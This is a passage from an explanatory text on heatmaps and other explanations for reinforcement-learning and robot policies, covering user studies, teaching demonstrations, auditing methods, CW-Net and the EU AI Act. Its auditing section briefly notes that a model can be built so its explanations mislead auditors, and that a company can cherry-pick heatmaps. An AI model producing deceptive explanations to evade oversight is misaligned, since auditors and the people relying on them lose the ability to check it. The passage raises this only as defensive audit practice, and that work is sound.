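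Software made the heatmaps by changing one property of an object at a time, such as turning a friendly fort into an enemy one, and recording how much the agent's predictions changed. It scaled brightness by the highest scores from 16,855 games, so participants could compare brightness across decisions.

The reward bars relied on an agent designed for the purpose. Its designers divided the reward into six types, such as damaging an enemy fort or destroying a city, and trained a separate network to predict each one. The agent adds the predictions together and picks the action with the highest total:

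$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

Each bar shows one $Q_c$. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) counts this as an advantage over heatmaps, because the bars faithfully represent the numbers behind the decision. But they don't explain why a network predicts a particular number, and the prediction may be wrong.

Participants worked through 14 decisions. Each time, they predicted the agent's target, then saw what it did along with their group's explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions. The researchers scored these descriptions, giving 25% for each of four basic ideas, with small additions for subtle points and deductions for errors.

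| Comparison of description scores | p-value |
|---|---|
| Heatmaps and bars, against neither | 0.005 |
| Everyone who saw bars, against everyone who did not | 0.012 |
| Everyone who saw heatmaps, against everyone who did not | 0.086 |

In every comparison, the people who saw more explanations did better. The evidence for heatmaps is the weakest because their comparison has the highest p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the explanations had no effect. The group that saw both kinds of explanation is included in each of the last two comparisons, and only that group did significantly better than the group that saw none.

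The descriptions also differed in content:

| Idea in the description | People who mentioned it | How many had seen the relevant explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to maximise its score | 46 | 36 had seen bars |
| The agent considers future rounds | 13 | 9 had seen bars |
| The agent expects penalties that it should not expect | 8 | 8 had seen bars |
| The agent behaves differently when close to death | 15 | 10 had seen heatmaps |

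About half of the participants saw each type of explanation. Even if heatmaps made no difference, there would be about a 15% chance that 10 or more of the 15 people in the last row had seen them. That result could be due to chance, and so could the result for future rounds, but the other two results are much stronger.

Educators could use the unnecessary penalties to teach reinforcement learning. During training, the agent sometimes attacked at random, and some of those attacks hit friendly objects. Its learning method, SARSA, estimates the value of the behaviour used in training, including random moves. The finished agent no longer attacked at random, but its predictions still included penalties for hitting friendly objects. The reward bars showed these penalties, but the study did not test whether anyone understood their cause.

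Better descriptions did not lead to consistently better predictions. Participants showed no sign of improving over the 14 decisions, and on two decisions every group did worse than the 25% expected from guessing. On three others, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. The group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. Anderson and colleagues think this group had too much information to process.

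The tutorial introduced the heatmaps as "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall". This is easy to remember but wrong, since the agent's networks receive the whole map at every decision. An object is dark when altering its tested properties barely changed the prediction. A teacher could say instead that bright objects changed the agent's prediction most when the software altered them.

### Choosing which moments to show

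Teachers must also decide which moments of an agent's behaviour to show. In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) compared the effects of this choice and of adding heatmaps. They trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents: one with the normal reward, one rewarded only for eating power pills, and one with an extra penalty of 100 when a ghost caught it.

The 133 participants, recruited online, watched short video summaries of the agents. Some summaries showed situations the agent was likely to meet. Others came from HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a program that picks varied situations in which the agent's action values differ greatly, so that the choice of action matters. Each participant saw one type of summary, with or without heatmaps, which made four groups of 33 or 34. Everyone played the game first, and those who would see heatmaps had to pass a quiz about them.

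Participants selected up to three objects that they thought mattered most to each agent and described its strategy. They also chose which of two agents they would want to play for them. The HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summaries led to significantly better choices of objects than the ordinary summaries. When the summaries had no heatmaps, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV also led to significantly better choices between agents.

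Adding heatmaps made no significant difference. There were weak signs that they helped people describe the agents' strategies when shown with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summaries, and choose between agents when shown with ordinary summaries. The descriptions suggest that heatmaps helped people recognize Pac-Man's position as a main source of information for the agent, whereas people without heatmaps knew only that Pac-Man was important. Two of the researchers wrote the correct answers in advance, so a high score means agreement with their account of the agents.

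Most participants did not mention the heatmaps when explaining their answers, and one wrote, "I do not believe that the green highlighting was useful or relevant". Another could not decide whether an AI that "looked" around the board was better than one that focused on a small area. Huber and colleagues note that heatmaps are hard to follow in a moving video, even with a pause button. They add that viewers must also work out how a highlighted object affects the agent's long-term plan, which image classification doesn't require.

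A teacher with limited time is probably better off choosing a few revealing moments than adding a heatmap to ordinary footage. A summary can include one situation where the agent eats a pill and another where it ignores one, which a single heatmap cannot show. Participants in the two studies never had to apply what they had learned to a different agent, so the studies did not test whether they had learned how reinforcement learning works.

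### Chess puzzles

A heatmap can also help people do the task themselves. Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 players with ratings between 1600 and 2000, roughly strong club level. Each puzzle appeared either on its own or with one of three heatmaps explaining the move chosen by the chess engine Stockfish:

| Help given | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
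| SARFA heatmap | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| Heatmap by the method of Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
| Heatmap of the change in the chosen move's value | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

Players did best with SARFA, which gives more weight to pieces that affect the chosen move more than they affect the alternative moves. The other two types of heatmap apparently made players do worse. The paper's text describes the value-change heatmaps as marginally better than no heatmap, but its table shows that players solved less than half as many puzzles with them and took longer.

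The table gives no margins of error. If the 600 answers were split evenly, SARFA's lead of 16 percentage points over no heatmap would be unlikely to be due to chance. But answers from the same player are not independent, so the result is less certain.

The improvement in players' scores does not show that the heatmap is faithful to Stockfish. The engine is strong enough to find the right move in most puzzles at this level, so a heatmap of the pieces involved in its move hints at the answer. A chess teacher could give the same hint by circling those pieces, without knowing anything about the engine. The circles might improve scores even more, although they would not be an attribution of the engine's decision.

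A faithful heatmap could also make players worse. If a weak engine chose a bad move because of an irrelevant pawn, the heatmap would highlight that pawn and lead the player away from the solution.

Puri and colleagues also asked three experts, all rated above 2200, to mark the pieces that mattered for the correct move in a separate set of 100 puzzles. A new study could use these markings as a control, showing them to some players and the SARFA heatmaps to others. If both groups improved equally, the benefit would not depend on anything specific to Stockfish in the heatmaps.

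The study also measured players' performance only while the heatmap was on the board, so it doesn't show what they learned from it. A test of learning should have players solve one set of puzzles with heatmaps and another set a week later without them, and compare their results with those of a group that solved both sets without heatmaps.

### Following a decision tree

In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) replaced the agent's network with a simpler policy that people can follow by hand. Their software reduces a Ms. Pac-Man screen to 16 numbers and records which action the agent takes. It then fits a decision tree, a flow chart that compares one number at a time with a threshold until it reaches an action. Fifty participants used the tree to work out which action it would choose in a few game states. They answered four questions and rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

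The paper concludes that its method preserves "human comprehensibility and trust". The study provides little support for this, because it had no comparison group and counted an answer as correct if it matched the tree, even if the original agent would have acted differently. In a moon-landing game, one of the paper's trees agreed with its agent in 78% of states, so someone who followed that tree perfectly would mispredict the agent in the other 22%.

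There is also a mismatch between the questions and the tree. The questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12, but the tree printed in the paper starts by checking feature 13, so a participant could not take the first step. The questions do fit a tree from an earlier version of the work, Qian, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*. One question can be answered like this:

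1. Feature 12 is 6,893, below the threshold of 14,173, so go left.
2. Feature 4 is 765, below 2,305, so go left.
3. Feature 2 is 6,188, below 6,695, so go left and choose action 7.

The human results therefore probably concern the older tree. The earlier paper reported a similar study with 30 people trained in reinforcement learning.

A participant could also follow the steps and get every question right without learning whether the agent avoids ghosts, because nobody knows what feature 12 represents, as both papers acknowledge. The moon-landing trees would be better for teaching because they compare physical quantities, such as the speed of descent, and students could test a rule by changing that speed.

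### Teaching demonstrations

*What Does Pi0.5 See?*, the guided tour in the *Pi0.5 Attention Analysis* demonstration, introduces the robot policy π0.5 through the task "pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket". One chart shows how much attention the words of the instruction receive from the image patches. "Basket" scores about 1.0, "soup" 0.61 and "the" 0.13. The page concludes that the model has learned to connect objects with their names and calls this "visual grounding in action".

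The chart doesn't show that, because it combines attention from all the image patches. The high score for "basket" could come from patches of bare table as well as from the basket. The scores must also have been rescaled, since the attention weights from any one patch sum to 1 and these three scores sum to more than 1. The page describes a neighbouring heatmap more carefully, as showing general relevance to the task and not the grounding of individual words.

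A class could start by replacing "basket" with "drawer" in the instruction when there is no drawer in the scene. This tests whether the chart simply favours nouns. If "drawer" scores as highly as "basket" did, the score cannot be evidence that the model has found the object.

Students should then test the robot's behaviour. Suppose the soup is at place A and a milk carton is at place B, as they always were in training. Students can change the named object, swap the two objects, or do both. This table shows what the robot would reach for under three explanations of its behaviour:

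| How the policy picks its target | "Milk", same layout | "Soup", objects swapped | "Milk", objects swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the named object by sight | Milk | Soup | Milk |
| Goes to the named object's usual place | Milk | Milk | Soup |
| Always goes to place A | Soup | Milk | Milk |

Swapping the objects can show whether the policy locates an object or reaches for a memorized position, which changing only the instruction cannot show. Students should record which object the gripper reaches for first, and run the original layout several times as a control. The result is hard to predict, since the policy that Grant and colleagues tested failed when the basket was moved slightly.

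Students could also test the tour's explanation for why the robot's arm is dark in the heatmap, which is that the policy already gets the arm's position from its joint readings. They could hide the arm in the camera image and, in a separate run, feed in slightly wrong joint readings. If the explanation is right, the wrong readings should disturb the movement much more than hiding the arm does. The tour's live explorer requires someone to run an analysis server, and changing the scene also requires a simulator, so many teachers would need to record these tests in advance.

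*Deep Reinforcement Learning Explainability* is easier to operate. It applies integrated gradients to a simulated moon lander, and users can move a slider to inspect the scores at different moments. They can also choose between two baselines, which makes it easy to show that the explanation depends on the baseline.

However, the demo passes the scores through a softmax and describes the results as "interpretable probability distributions". Suppose three inputs have scores of 2, 0 and −2. Softmax turns these into 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The third input opposed the output as strongly as the first supported it, but now it looks irrelevant, while the second seems to have contributed something. Students may also mistake 0.87 for the probability of an event. A bar chart of the original positive and negative scores would be easier to interpret correctly.

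A third demo has no heatmap but could be the most useful starting point for experiments. *A real robot policy (neural net + physics) running 100% in the browser* shows a simulated arm picking up cubes. The policy, an ACT model with about 16 million parameters, receives the arm's joint readings and two camera images rendered from the simulated scene. If a teacher or developer added a way to drag objects, students could move a cube, have the cameras show the new scene normally, and test a claim about the policy without buying a robot.

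None of these demos reports what its users learned, and none of the studies above measured learning in a classroom or museum. Teachers who use heatmaps will therefore need to test what their own students learn.

### A lesson with the cube and the fixture

A one-hour simulator lesson can use the invented robot arm. The teacher trains two policies from the same starting model, keeping the vision encoder frozen. Arm 1 learns from demonstrations in which the cube is always 10 centimetres to the left of the fixture. For Arm 2, the fixture is in a different place in each demonstration. The teacher also prepares an overlay that uses only the vision encoder, so both arms produce the same heatmap for the same image.

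1. **Predict (10 minutes).** Students watch both arms pick up the cube in the usual layout. They write down where each gripper will land if only the fixture moves 10 centimetres to the right, and how confident they are.
2. **View (10 minutes).** Half of the class watches the clips again with the heatmap, and the other half watches them again without it. Everyone answers the same question a second time and writes a claim that could turn out wrong, such as "Arm 1 finds the cube by sight, so it will reach the cube wherever the fixture is."
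3. **Intervene (20 minutes).** Students move the fixture alone, the cube alone and then both together. They run each layout several times and measure where the gripper lands.
4. **Revise (20 minutes).** Students rewrite their claims and name the result that made them change or keep each one. They then predict a new layout in which the cube moves 5 centimetres left and the fixture 5 centimetres right. An arm that steers by the fixture should land 10 centimetres to the right of the cube.

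If Arm 1 has learned to steer by the fixture, students will see two arms with identical heatmaps go to different places. The teacher should run the layouts beforehand, because training may not produce the intended shortcut. This lesson follows the advice of Atrey and colleagues to treat heatmaps as a source of hypotheses.

The first two sets of answers show whether the heatmap helped or misled the class. If students who saw it become more confident that Arm 1 will reach the cube, while the others do not, the heatmap has probably given them a false belief. The group that did not see the heatmap controls for the effect of watching the clips twice.

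One class is too small to detect anything but a very large effect. If 12 of 15 students answered correctly with the heatmap and 6 of 15 without it, a difference at least that large in either direction would still occur by chance about 6% of the time. Teachers could combine results from several classes that use the same materials.

A week later, the teacher can test whether students can apply the idea to reinforcement learning. The teacher tells them that the CoinRun agent was trained with the coin always at the end of the level, but not what it did afterwards. The teacher then asks where the agent might go if the coin is somewhere else, and what they would change in its training. Students who understood the lesson, and not only the robot arm example, should suspect that the agent will run to the end of the level.

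## Auditors: what a heatmap can support as evidence

An auditor signs a statement about how a policy behaves, and other people act on it without repeating the tests. An auditor who misreads a heatmap may therefore certify a faulty robot for use, whereas a developer who makes the same mistake may waste an afternoon. The statement also has to hold across many conditions, most of which nobody has recorded, and the company under audit often decides what the auditor sees.

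Selection alone can make accurate heatmaps misleading. Suppose a robot arm steers by the fixture in 30% of its attempts and by the cube in the rest, and every heatmap shows this faithfully. If the auditor picks 20 attempts at random, the chance that none shows the fixture is $0.7^{20}$, or about 0.08%. But a company that picks the 20 itself could leave out every attempt that does. It can also compute several kinds of heatmap for each frame and hand over the one that looks best. The auditor should therefore choose the recordings, set the method and display settings in advance, and ask how many other heatmaps the company made.

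### Levels of access

What an auditor can check depends on what the company provides:

| Access | What the auditor can do | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshots and videos chosen by the company | Check that they come with a stated method and settings | What the other frames look like |
| Sending inputs and receiving actions ("black-box" access) | Run masking and insertion tests | Whether the robot runs the same policy |
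| The robot or a good simulator | Move objects and watch whole attempts | What happens inside the network |
| Weights and code ("white-box" access) | Compute gradients, run parameter-randomisation checks, replay recorded decisions exactly | How the policy behaves in scenes nobody has tried |
| Training recordings | Look for objects that always appear together | Whether the policy relies on the coincidence |

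For the cube and the fixture, the training recordings might be the quickest place to start. An auditor could measure the gap between the two objects in each demonstration, find that it never varies, and know what to move before looking at any heatmaps.

A company can build a model whose explanations mislead, so an auditor can't rely on heatmaps the company computed, or on explanations delivered through the same interface as the actions. Auditors who have the weights can compute the heatmaps independently, and can check that their file matches the one on the robot by comparing cryptographic fingerprints. Even then, the audit needs tests of behaviour whose results don't depend on any explanation.

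If the company withholds the weights, an auditor might try a stand-in model. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for language-model agents, which act by sending commands to other software. The auditor asks a question about one action, such as which rule governed a flight cancellation or where the reservation number came from. Small open models rank the earlier steps in the record, using gradients and similarity to the question. These two questions have different answers even though they concern the same action, much as the arm's sideways movement and its grip can depend on different objects.

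The full system needed no access to the agent's own model. It found the right source for 64.5% of the questions, compared with 60.4% for the strongest competitor, so more than a third of its answers were still wrong. The system traces an action through the visible record, which Liu and colleagues distinguish from finding the action's causes in the model's internal computation.

Auditing a stand-in network would be riskier for the robot arm. Two networks trained on the same demonstrations could differ on the point being audited, with one relying on the cube and the other on the fixture, so a heatmap of one can't show which object the other relies on.

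### An input used on one occasion

Heatmaps are more helpful for establishing that the arm used the fixture during one particular movement than for any broader claim, but only if the auditor can reproduce the decision. That requires the image as the network received it, the joint readings, the instruction, the random noise and the exact weights. The auditor should first rerun the policy on these records. If the action differs, something is missing from the log, and a heatmap of the rerun would explain a different decision.

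The auditor can then use the heatmap to choose which region to test. If the fixture is bright in the heatmap, the auditor can replace it in the image with bare table, measure how much the sideways command changes, and do the same to 99 other regions of equal size and shape. A region with no special importance would have only a 1% chance of producing the largest change of the 100.

That figure assumes the auditor chose the fixture without seeing the effect of hiding it. If the heatmap came from masking the same frame, the fixture is bright because hiding it already had a large effect, and the new test mostly repeats the old one. A different kind of masking makes the second test more informative.

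The auditor could then sign a statement such as "On this frame, removing the fixture from the image changed the sideways command by 4 centimetres per second, more than removing any of 99 comparable regions." A claim that the arm did *not* use the cube is harder to support, because if the arm can steer by either the fixture or the cube, both can be dark on the heatmap.

### An input the policy must never use

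Some audits check whether a policy obeys a prohibition. For example, a robot that hands parts to workers might be prohibited from basing its movements on their faces. One confirmed case in which a face changed the robot's movement would show that it broke this rule, and a heatmap is a reasonable way to search for such a case.

Even many heatmaps showing little attribution on faces would not prove that the policy ignores them. The policy may use faces only in rare situations that the recordings do not include. When a cue is absent, heatmaps give no clear warning that the model relies on it, as with the hospital tag in the X-ray study. Rescaling each frame's heatmap can also hide a weak dependence.

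Removing the input gives much stronger evidence than a heatmap does. If software blanks out every face before the image reaches the network, the policy cannot use the blanked pixels. The auditor can check this by reading the code and counting how often the software misses a face. But the policy might still recognise people by their height or clothing, so whoever makes the claim has to specify whether it covers faces or identity.

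If the company won't remove the input, the auditor can change the face in a recorded image, keep everything else the same (including the noise), and measure how much the action changes. Repeating this on randomly chosen images supports a claim about how often changing the face alters the action by more than a stated amount, but it can't show that this never happens.

### Safety in new conditions

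A heatmap is almost no evidence that a policy will behave safely in conditions it has not encountered. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for a large family of attribution methods, policies with identical attribution scores on the current input can behave differently when the input changes. In Atrey and colleagues' Amidar experiments, the heatmaps also did not show which altered games the agent would play badly.

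The auditor can still use heatmaps to decide which conditions to test. If a strip of tape on the table is bright in the heatmaps from several near misses, the auditor can add scenes without the tape. A false lead adds only a few extra trials. If masking confirms that the policy relies on the tape, the auditor has a good reason not to sign off until someone has tested the robot without the tape.

### The cause of an accident

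Suppose the arm knocks over a bottle at step 60 while executing an action chunk that the policy computed at step 40, from an older image. The gripper came near the bottle because it had been drifting towards the fixture since step 20. If a heatmap of the last camera image highlights the bottle, an investigator may conclude that the policy misjudged where the bottle was. The heatmap could be entirely faithful about step 60 and still draw attention to the wrong moment.

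The claim that the fixture caused the collision means that the collision would have been less likely with the fixture elsewhere. The investigator can test this by restarting from the situation at step 20, on the real table or in a simulator, with the fixture in its original place and then in other places. If the arm hits the bottle in 18 of 20 runs with the fixture in its original place and in 1 of 20 with it elsewhere, the fixture's position was probably a cause. It need not be the only cause, since someone also placed the bottle within reach, and someone recorded demonstrations in which the fixture never moved relative to the cube. A heatmap cannot show how to divide responsibility for the collision among these causes.

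The investigator also needs to know which part of the machine caused the movement. Many robots have an emergency stop or another safety system that can override the learned policy, and a heatmap of the policy cannot explain a movement the policy did not cause.

### The Motional and MIT system

This happened during tests of CW-Net, a system that explains a self-driving car's decisions while it drives. Engineers at the self-driving company Motional and researchers at MIT developed it and published the results in *Nature* in September 2026. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers inserted a classifier into the middle of the car's planner, the network that chooses its path. The classifier scores concepts such as "close to cyclist", and the last part of the planner must use those scores. People in the car therefore see named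 concepts instead of a heatmap.

In one test, the car kept stopping for a cyclist, and the safety driver assumed that the planner had taken the cyclist into account. The CW-Net display indicated that it had not. According to the Motional account, *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), the car had detected the cyclist, but a backup safety system was braking. After seeing the display, the driver became more cautious around the cyclist.

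Tomov also writes that if the car brakes, "it's because a given concept triggered it". The cyclist test contradicts this, because the car braked without the planner's help. The guarantee can cover only the planner, and an auditor would have to say so clearly in any report about the whole car.

The researchers based their claim of faithfulness mainly on the system's design. If the last part of the planner receives only the concept scores, its chosen path must depend on them. But the design does not guarantee that a score measures the concept it is labelled with. A score labelled "approaching stopped vehicle" could rise because of a shadow or a kerb. MIT News credits CW-Net's training set of 130 million labelled examples with making its concepts accurate in a wide range of settings.

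In one of the road tests, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the operator blamed the cone. The researchers removed it, but the car still stopped. The display then showed the concept of a stopped vehicle ahead, although there was none. Removing the cone ruled out the operator's explanation but did not confirm the one on the display. To test that one directly, the researchers could set the stopped-vehicle score to zero and check whether the planner still stops the car.

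The main tests with people measured usefulness. The explanations helped a safety driver predict the car's behaviour in surprising situations on a private track, and they significantly improved predictions in larger online studies based on real driving in Las Vegas. This is better evidence than satisfaction ratings. An earlier paper on CW-Net by Kenny, Tomov and Shah (2024) also reports that the explanations improved the driver's mental model of the car. An auditor cannot learn from any of these results how often the displayed concept is wrong.

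An auditor would also need to confirm which planner the company intends to use. The researchers trained CW-Net to imitate existing planners, and Tomov reports that its driving capability differed by less than 1% from that of leading driving algorithms. Two planners with almost the same overall score can still brake in different places. If the company sells cars with the original planner, CW-Net's explanations describe a close imitation of that planner rather than the original itself.

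Finally, an explanation can be correct but arrive too late. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* (2026) notes that the researchers have not yet shown that drivers get the information early enough to intervene reliably.

### What EU law requires

The articles on transparency and human oversight in the EU's AI Act do not require heatmaps or any other attribution method. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output", where a deployer is a person or organisation that uses the system. The European Commission's *Article 13* also requires the instructions for use to describe, "where applicable", any capability the system has to provide information relevant to explaining its output. A company would have to describe a live overlay if it supplied one, but it could meet the transparency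 requirement in another way.

The same article requires the instructions to be correct and to disclose known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy. If the arm's manual described an overlay of the vision encoder as "what the robot bases its movements on", that description would be hard to defend as correct. Once a developer has confirmed that moving the fixture makes the arm miss, the fixture's position is a known circumstance that the manual should mention.

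Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. A heatmap could help them interpret the output, but it could also make it harder to stay aware of this bias.

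Neither article applies yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the dates after that summer's amendments:

| Type of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in regulated products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the amendments, refers to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it concerned quality management. Auditors therefore have no official EU standard for deciding whether an explanation is good enough.

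*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* (2026) explains that the amendments moved machinery, which includes factory robots, out of the full high-risk regime. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The duties in Articles 13 and 14 should therefore apply to high-risk robot arms through machinery law.

An arm that only picks up cubes may not be subject to these rules at all. The European Union narrowed its definition of "safety component" to systems whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and excluded those that solely provide automation or convenience. A policy that stops the arm when a hand comes near would qualify as a safety component much more easily than one that chooses where to grip.

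When EU authorities write certain aviation rules for AI safety components, they must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account. Those requirements include Articles 13 and 14, so the authorities must consider transparency, again without a prescribed method of explanation.

### An audit of the cube and the fixture

Suppose the arm's manufacturer says it has fixed the shortcut and asks an auditor to certify that the arm "finds the cube wherever the fixture stands". The auditor first turns this into a claim that a test could refute. The gripper must close within 1 centimetre of the cube's centre in more than 99% of attempts, with the cube and fixture anywhere in a marked area, the usual instruction, and the factory's normal day and night lighting.

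The audit then goes as follows:

1. The auditor records the fingerprint of the weights, along with the software version and camera settings. A later change to any of them means that the certificate no longer describes the robot.
2. Before any testing, the auditor deposits a dated plan with a third party. It sets the number of attempts at 300 and counts an attempt as a failure if the gripper closes too far from the cube or never closes. It also states which faults, such as a power cut, allow a repeat.
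3. The auditor draws 20 recordings at random and computes heatmaps of the sideways command. If they highlight something unexpected, such as a strip of tape, the plan adds scenes with the tape elsewhere or missing.
4. A random-number generator chooses a new layout for each attempt. The fixture stands between 0 and 40 centimetres to the right of its usual place beside the cube, so its position no longer gives the cube away. The plan leaves out layouts with the fixture to the left of the cube, where it would block the arm.
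5. The auditor runs all 300 attempts, half by day and half by night, and records where the gripper closes. At one minute each, they take five hours.

The threshold comes from a short calculation. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of no failures in 300 is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ that would make such a clean result only 5% likely:

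$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

With no failures, the auditor can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. A single failure would be enough to miss the target:

| Failures in 300 attempts | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.1% |
| 3 | 2.6% |

The plan must not let the auditor keep adding attempts until the result looks good. An auditor who wants to allow for one failure can plan 473 attempts from the start and still support the 1% limit if no more than one fails. Showing that the failure rate is much lower, below 1 in 10,000, takes about 30,000 attempts without a failure, or 500 hours.

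The limit holds only for the mix of conditions that the auditor sampled. The night shift had 150 attempts, so a clean result there supports a limit of only about 2% for night work. The audit provides no evidence about a fixture on the left, a blue cube or a dirty lens. If the auditor had used 30 layouts ten times each, and the arm had done the same thing on every repeat of a layout, there would be only 30 independent results and the limit would rise to 9.5%.

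The measured positions can also reveal a dependence too weak to cause failures. Suppose the fixture still has a weight of 0.01 in the arm's steering, so that moving it 40 centimetres shifts the landing point by 0.4 centimetres. If the landing point otherwise varies with a standard deviation of 0.15 centimetres, the arm will almost certainly pass all 300 attempts. But a line fitted to the landing errors against the fixture's displacement would have a slope of about 0.01, with a standard error of 0.00075. The auditor could certify that the arm finds the cube in these conditions, but not that it ignores the fixture.

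If the arm fails, the auditor can give the manufacturer the recordings and heatmaps of the failed attempts as leads for repair. A repaired policy has new weights, so it needs a new audit with freshly drawn layouts. The new report should include the earlier failure. If the arm passes, the certificate should list the sampled area, the lighting, the instruction, the number of attempts and the fingerprint of the policy. The heatmaps can go in an appendix on how the auditor chose the test conditions.

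## Why people over-trust heatmaps and what reduces it

An operator who sees the heatmaps in the appendix of the robot arm's audit report may become more confident than 300 attempts can justify. To measure this over-trust, researchers need to know in advance which decisions are correct and record which ones people accept.

### Counting accepted errors

Suppose a policy makes 100 decisions, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. People judge each one, either letting the robot go ahead or stopping it. One group sees heatmaps and the other does not. In this invented example, the results are:

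| | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions accepted | 70 | 78 |
| Right decisions rejected | 10 | 2 |
| Wrong decisions accepted | 8 | 15 |
| Wrong decisions rejected | 12 | 5 |
| Correct judgements | 82 | 83 |

The heatmaps mostly made people more willing to accept decisions, whether right or wrong. People who saw them accepted 75% of the wrong decisions, up from 40%, and rejected 2.5% of the right ones, down from 12.5%, even though the last row suggests that the heatmaps had almost no effect.

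With the heatmaps, there were 8 fewer needless stops but 7 more accepted errors, so they reduce the total loss only if an accepted error is less than about 1.14 times as harmful as a needless stop. If a needless stop wastes one minute and an accepted bad grasp wastes an hour, the heatmaps raise the total time lost from 490 minutes to 902.

A total score can be even more misleading when errors are rare. If the policy were right 95 times in 100 and people accepted right and wrong decisions at the same rates as before, correct judgements would rise from about 86 to 94. The heatmaps would seem to work very well, although people would still accept three quarters of the errors. A study should therefore include plenty of wrong decisions and report the acceptance rates for right and wrong decisions separately.

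These counts measure reliance, which is what people do. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) define trust separately, as psychological confidence in a system. The two can differ, because people can feel uneasy about a robot and still never stop it.

### Three experiments on reliance

The best experiments tested decision aids and data-science models, not control policies. Participants judged recommendations or charts at a desk and did not watch a robot move.

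For *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 crowd workers, not all of whom passed the screening questions. The tasks were to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, and to answer logic questions from a law school entrance test. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which for the reviews meant highlighted words. In one version, the attribution method LIME chose the words, so the explanation was fairly similar to a heatmap.

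On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time. With highlights for the AI's chosen answer added, the figure was 88%, a difference that could easily be chance. The explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, much as in the invented example. Each review had only two possible labels, so a person who answered wrongly when the AI was wrong had accepted its error.

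For the book reviews, however, highlights raised accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suspect that people learned to rely on the AI less because they got feedback after every answer and most could spot those errors unaided.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to look at photographs of meals, find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time and explained its suggested replacements. People found the right ingredient in 56% of questions with this help and 42% without it. But on the questions that the AI got wrong, people with its help were right only 8% of the time, compared with 49% for people with no AI, so the advice led many of them to miss an answer they could have found alone. Every version of the advice included an explanation,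 so this study cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice, but the experiment by Bansal and colleagues can.

Expertise only partly protects people from over-trusting explanations. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists use one of two popular explanation tools on a model that predicts income. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise, such as replacing some ages with the average, 38, which produced a strange spike in predicted income at that age. Participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems on average, yet rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

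In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, some saw charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. This group was less confident that the model was reasonable, but rated it about as ready for deployment as people who saw the correct charts. Across all groups, roughly two thirds gave ratings above neutral. More experienced participants were less easily misled.

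### Why a heatmap persuades

One proposed cause is that people treat an explanation as a sign of competence without examining its content. Buçinca and colleagues argue that checking every explanation takes effort, so people form a general impression of the AI instead. The comments Bansal and colleagues collected fit this. In the sample they analysed, only 17 people, about 5%, described using the explanations to check the AI's reasoning, while 29 used them to read faster. Some of the data scientists also trusted their tool because it was popular, and one reasoned that it "must be doing something right".

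An experiment on simulated driving shows how far this impression can spread. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, showed 232 people videos of a car that always drove correctly. Each scenario came in three versions with identical driving but different spoken and written explanations:

| Explanation | Example, as the car brakes for a pedestrian | Confidence in the car's driving, out of 10 |
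|---|---|---|
| Correct | Braking for a pedestrian | 5.16 |
| Wrong reason | Braking for a cyclist | 3.68 |
| Wrong action and reason | Merging right because of a cyclist | 2.84 |

People rated the driving lower because of the explanation. The same habit could lead them to overrate a bad policy that has a convincing heatmap. However, the study had no version without explanations, so it can't show that a correct explanation raises confidence. The content of the explanation clearly mattered, as it did with the rearranged charts. But an unfaithful heatmap may contain no visible mistake, unlike an explanation that confuses a pedestrian with a cyclist.

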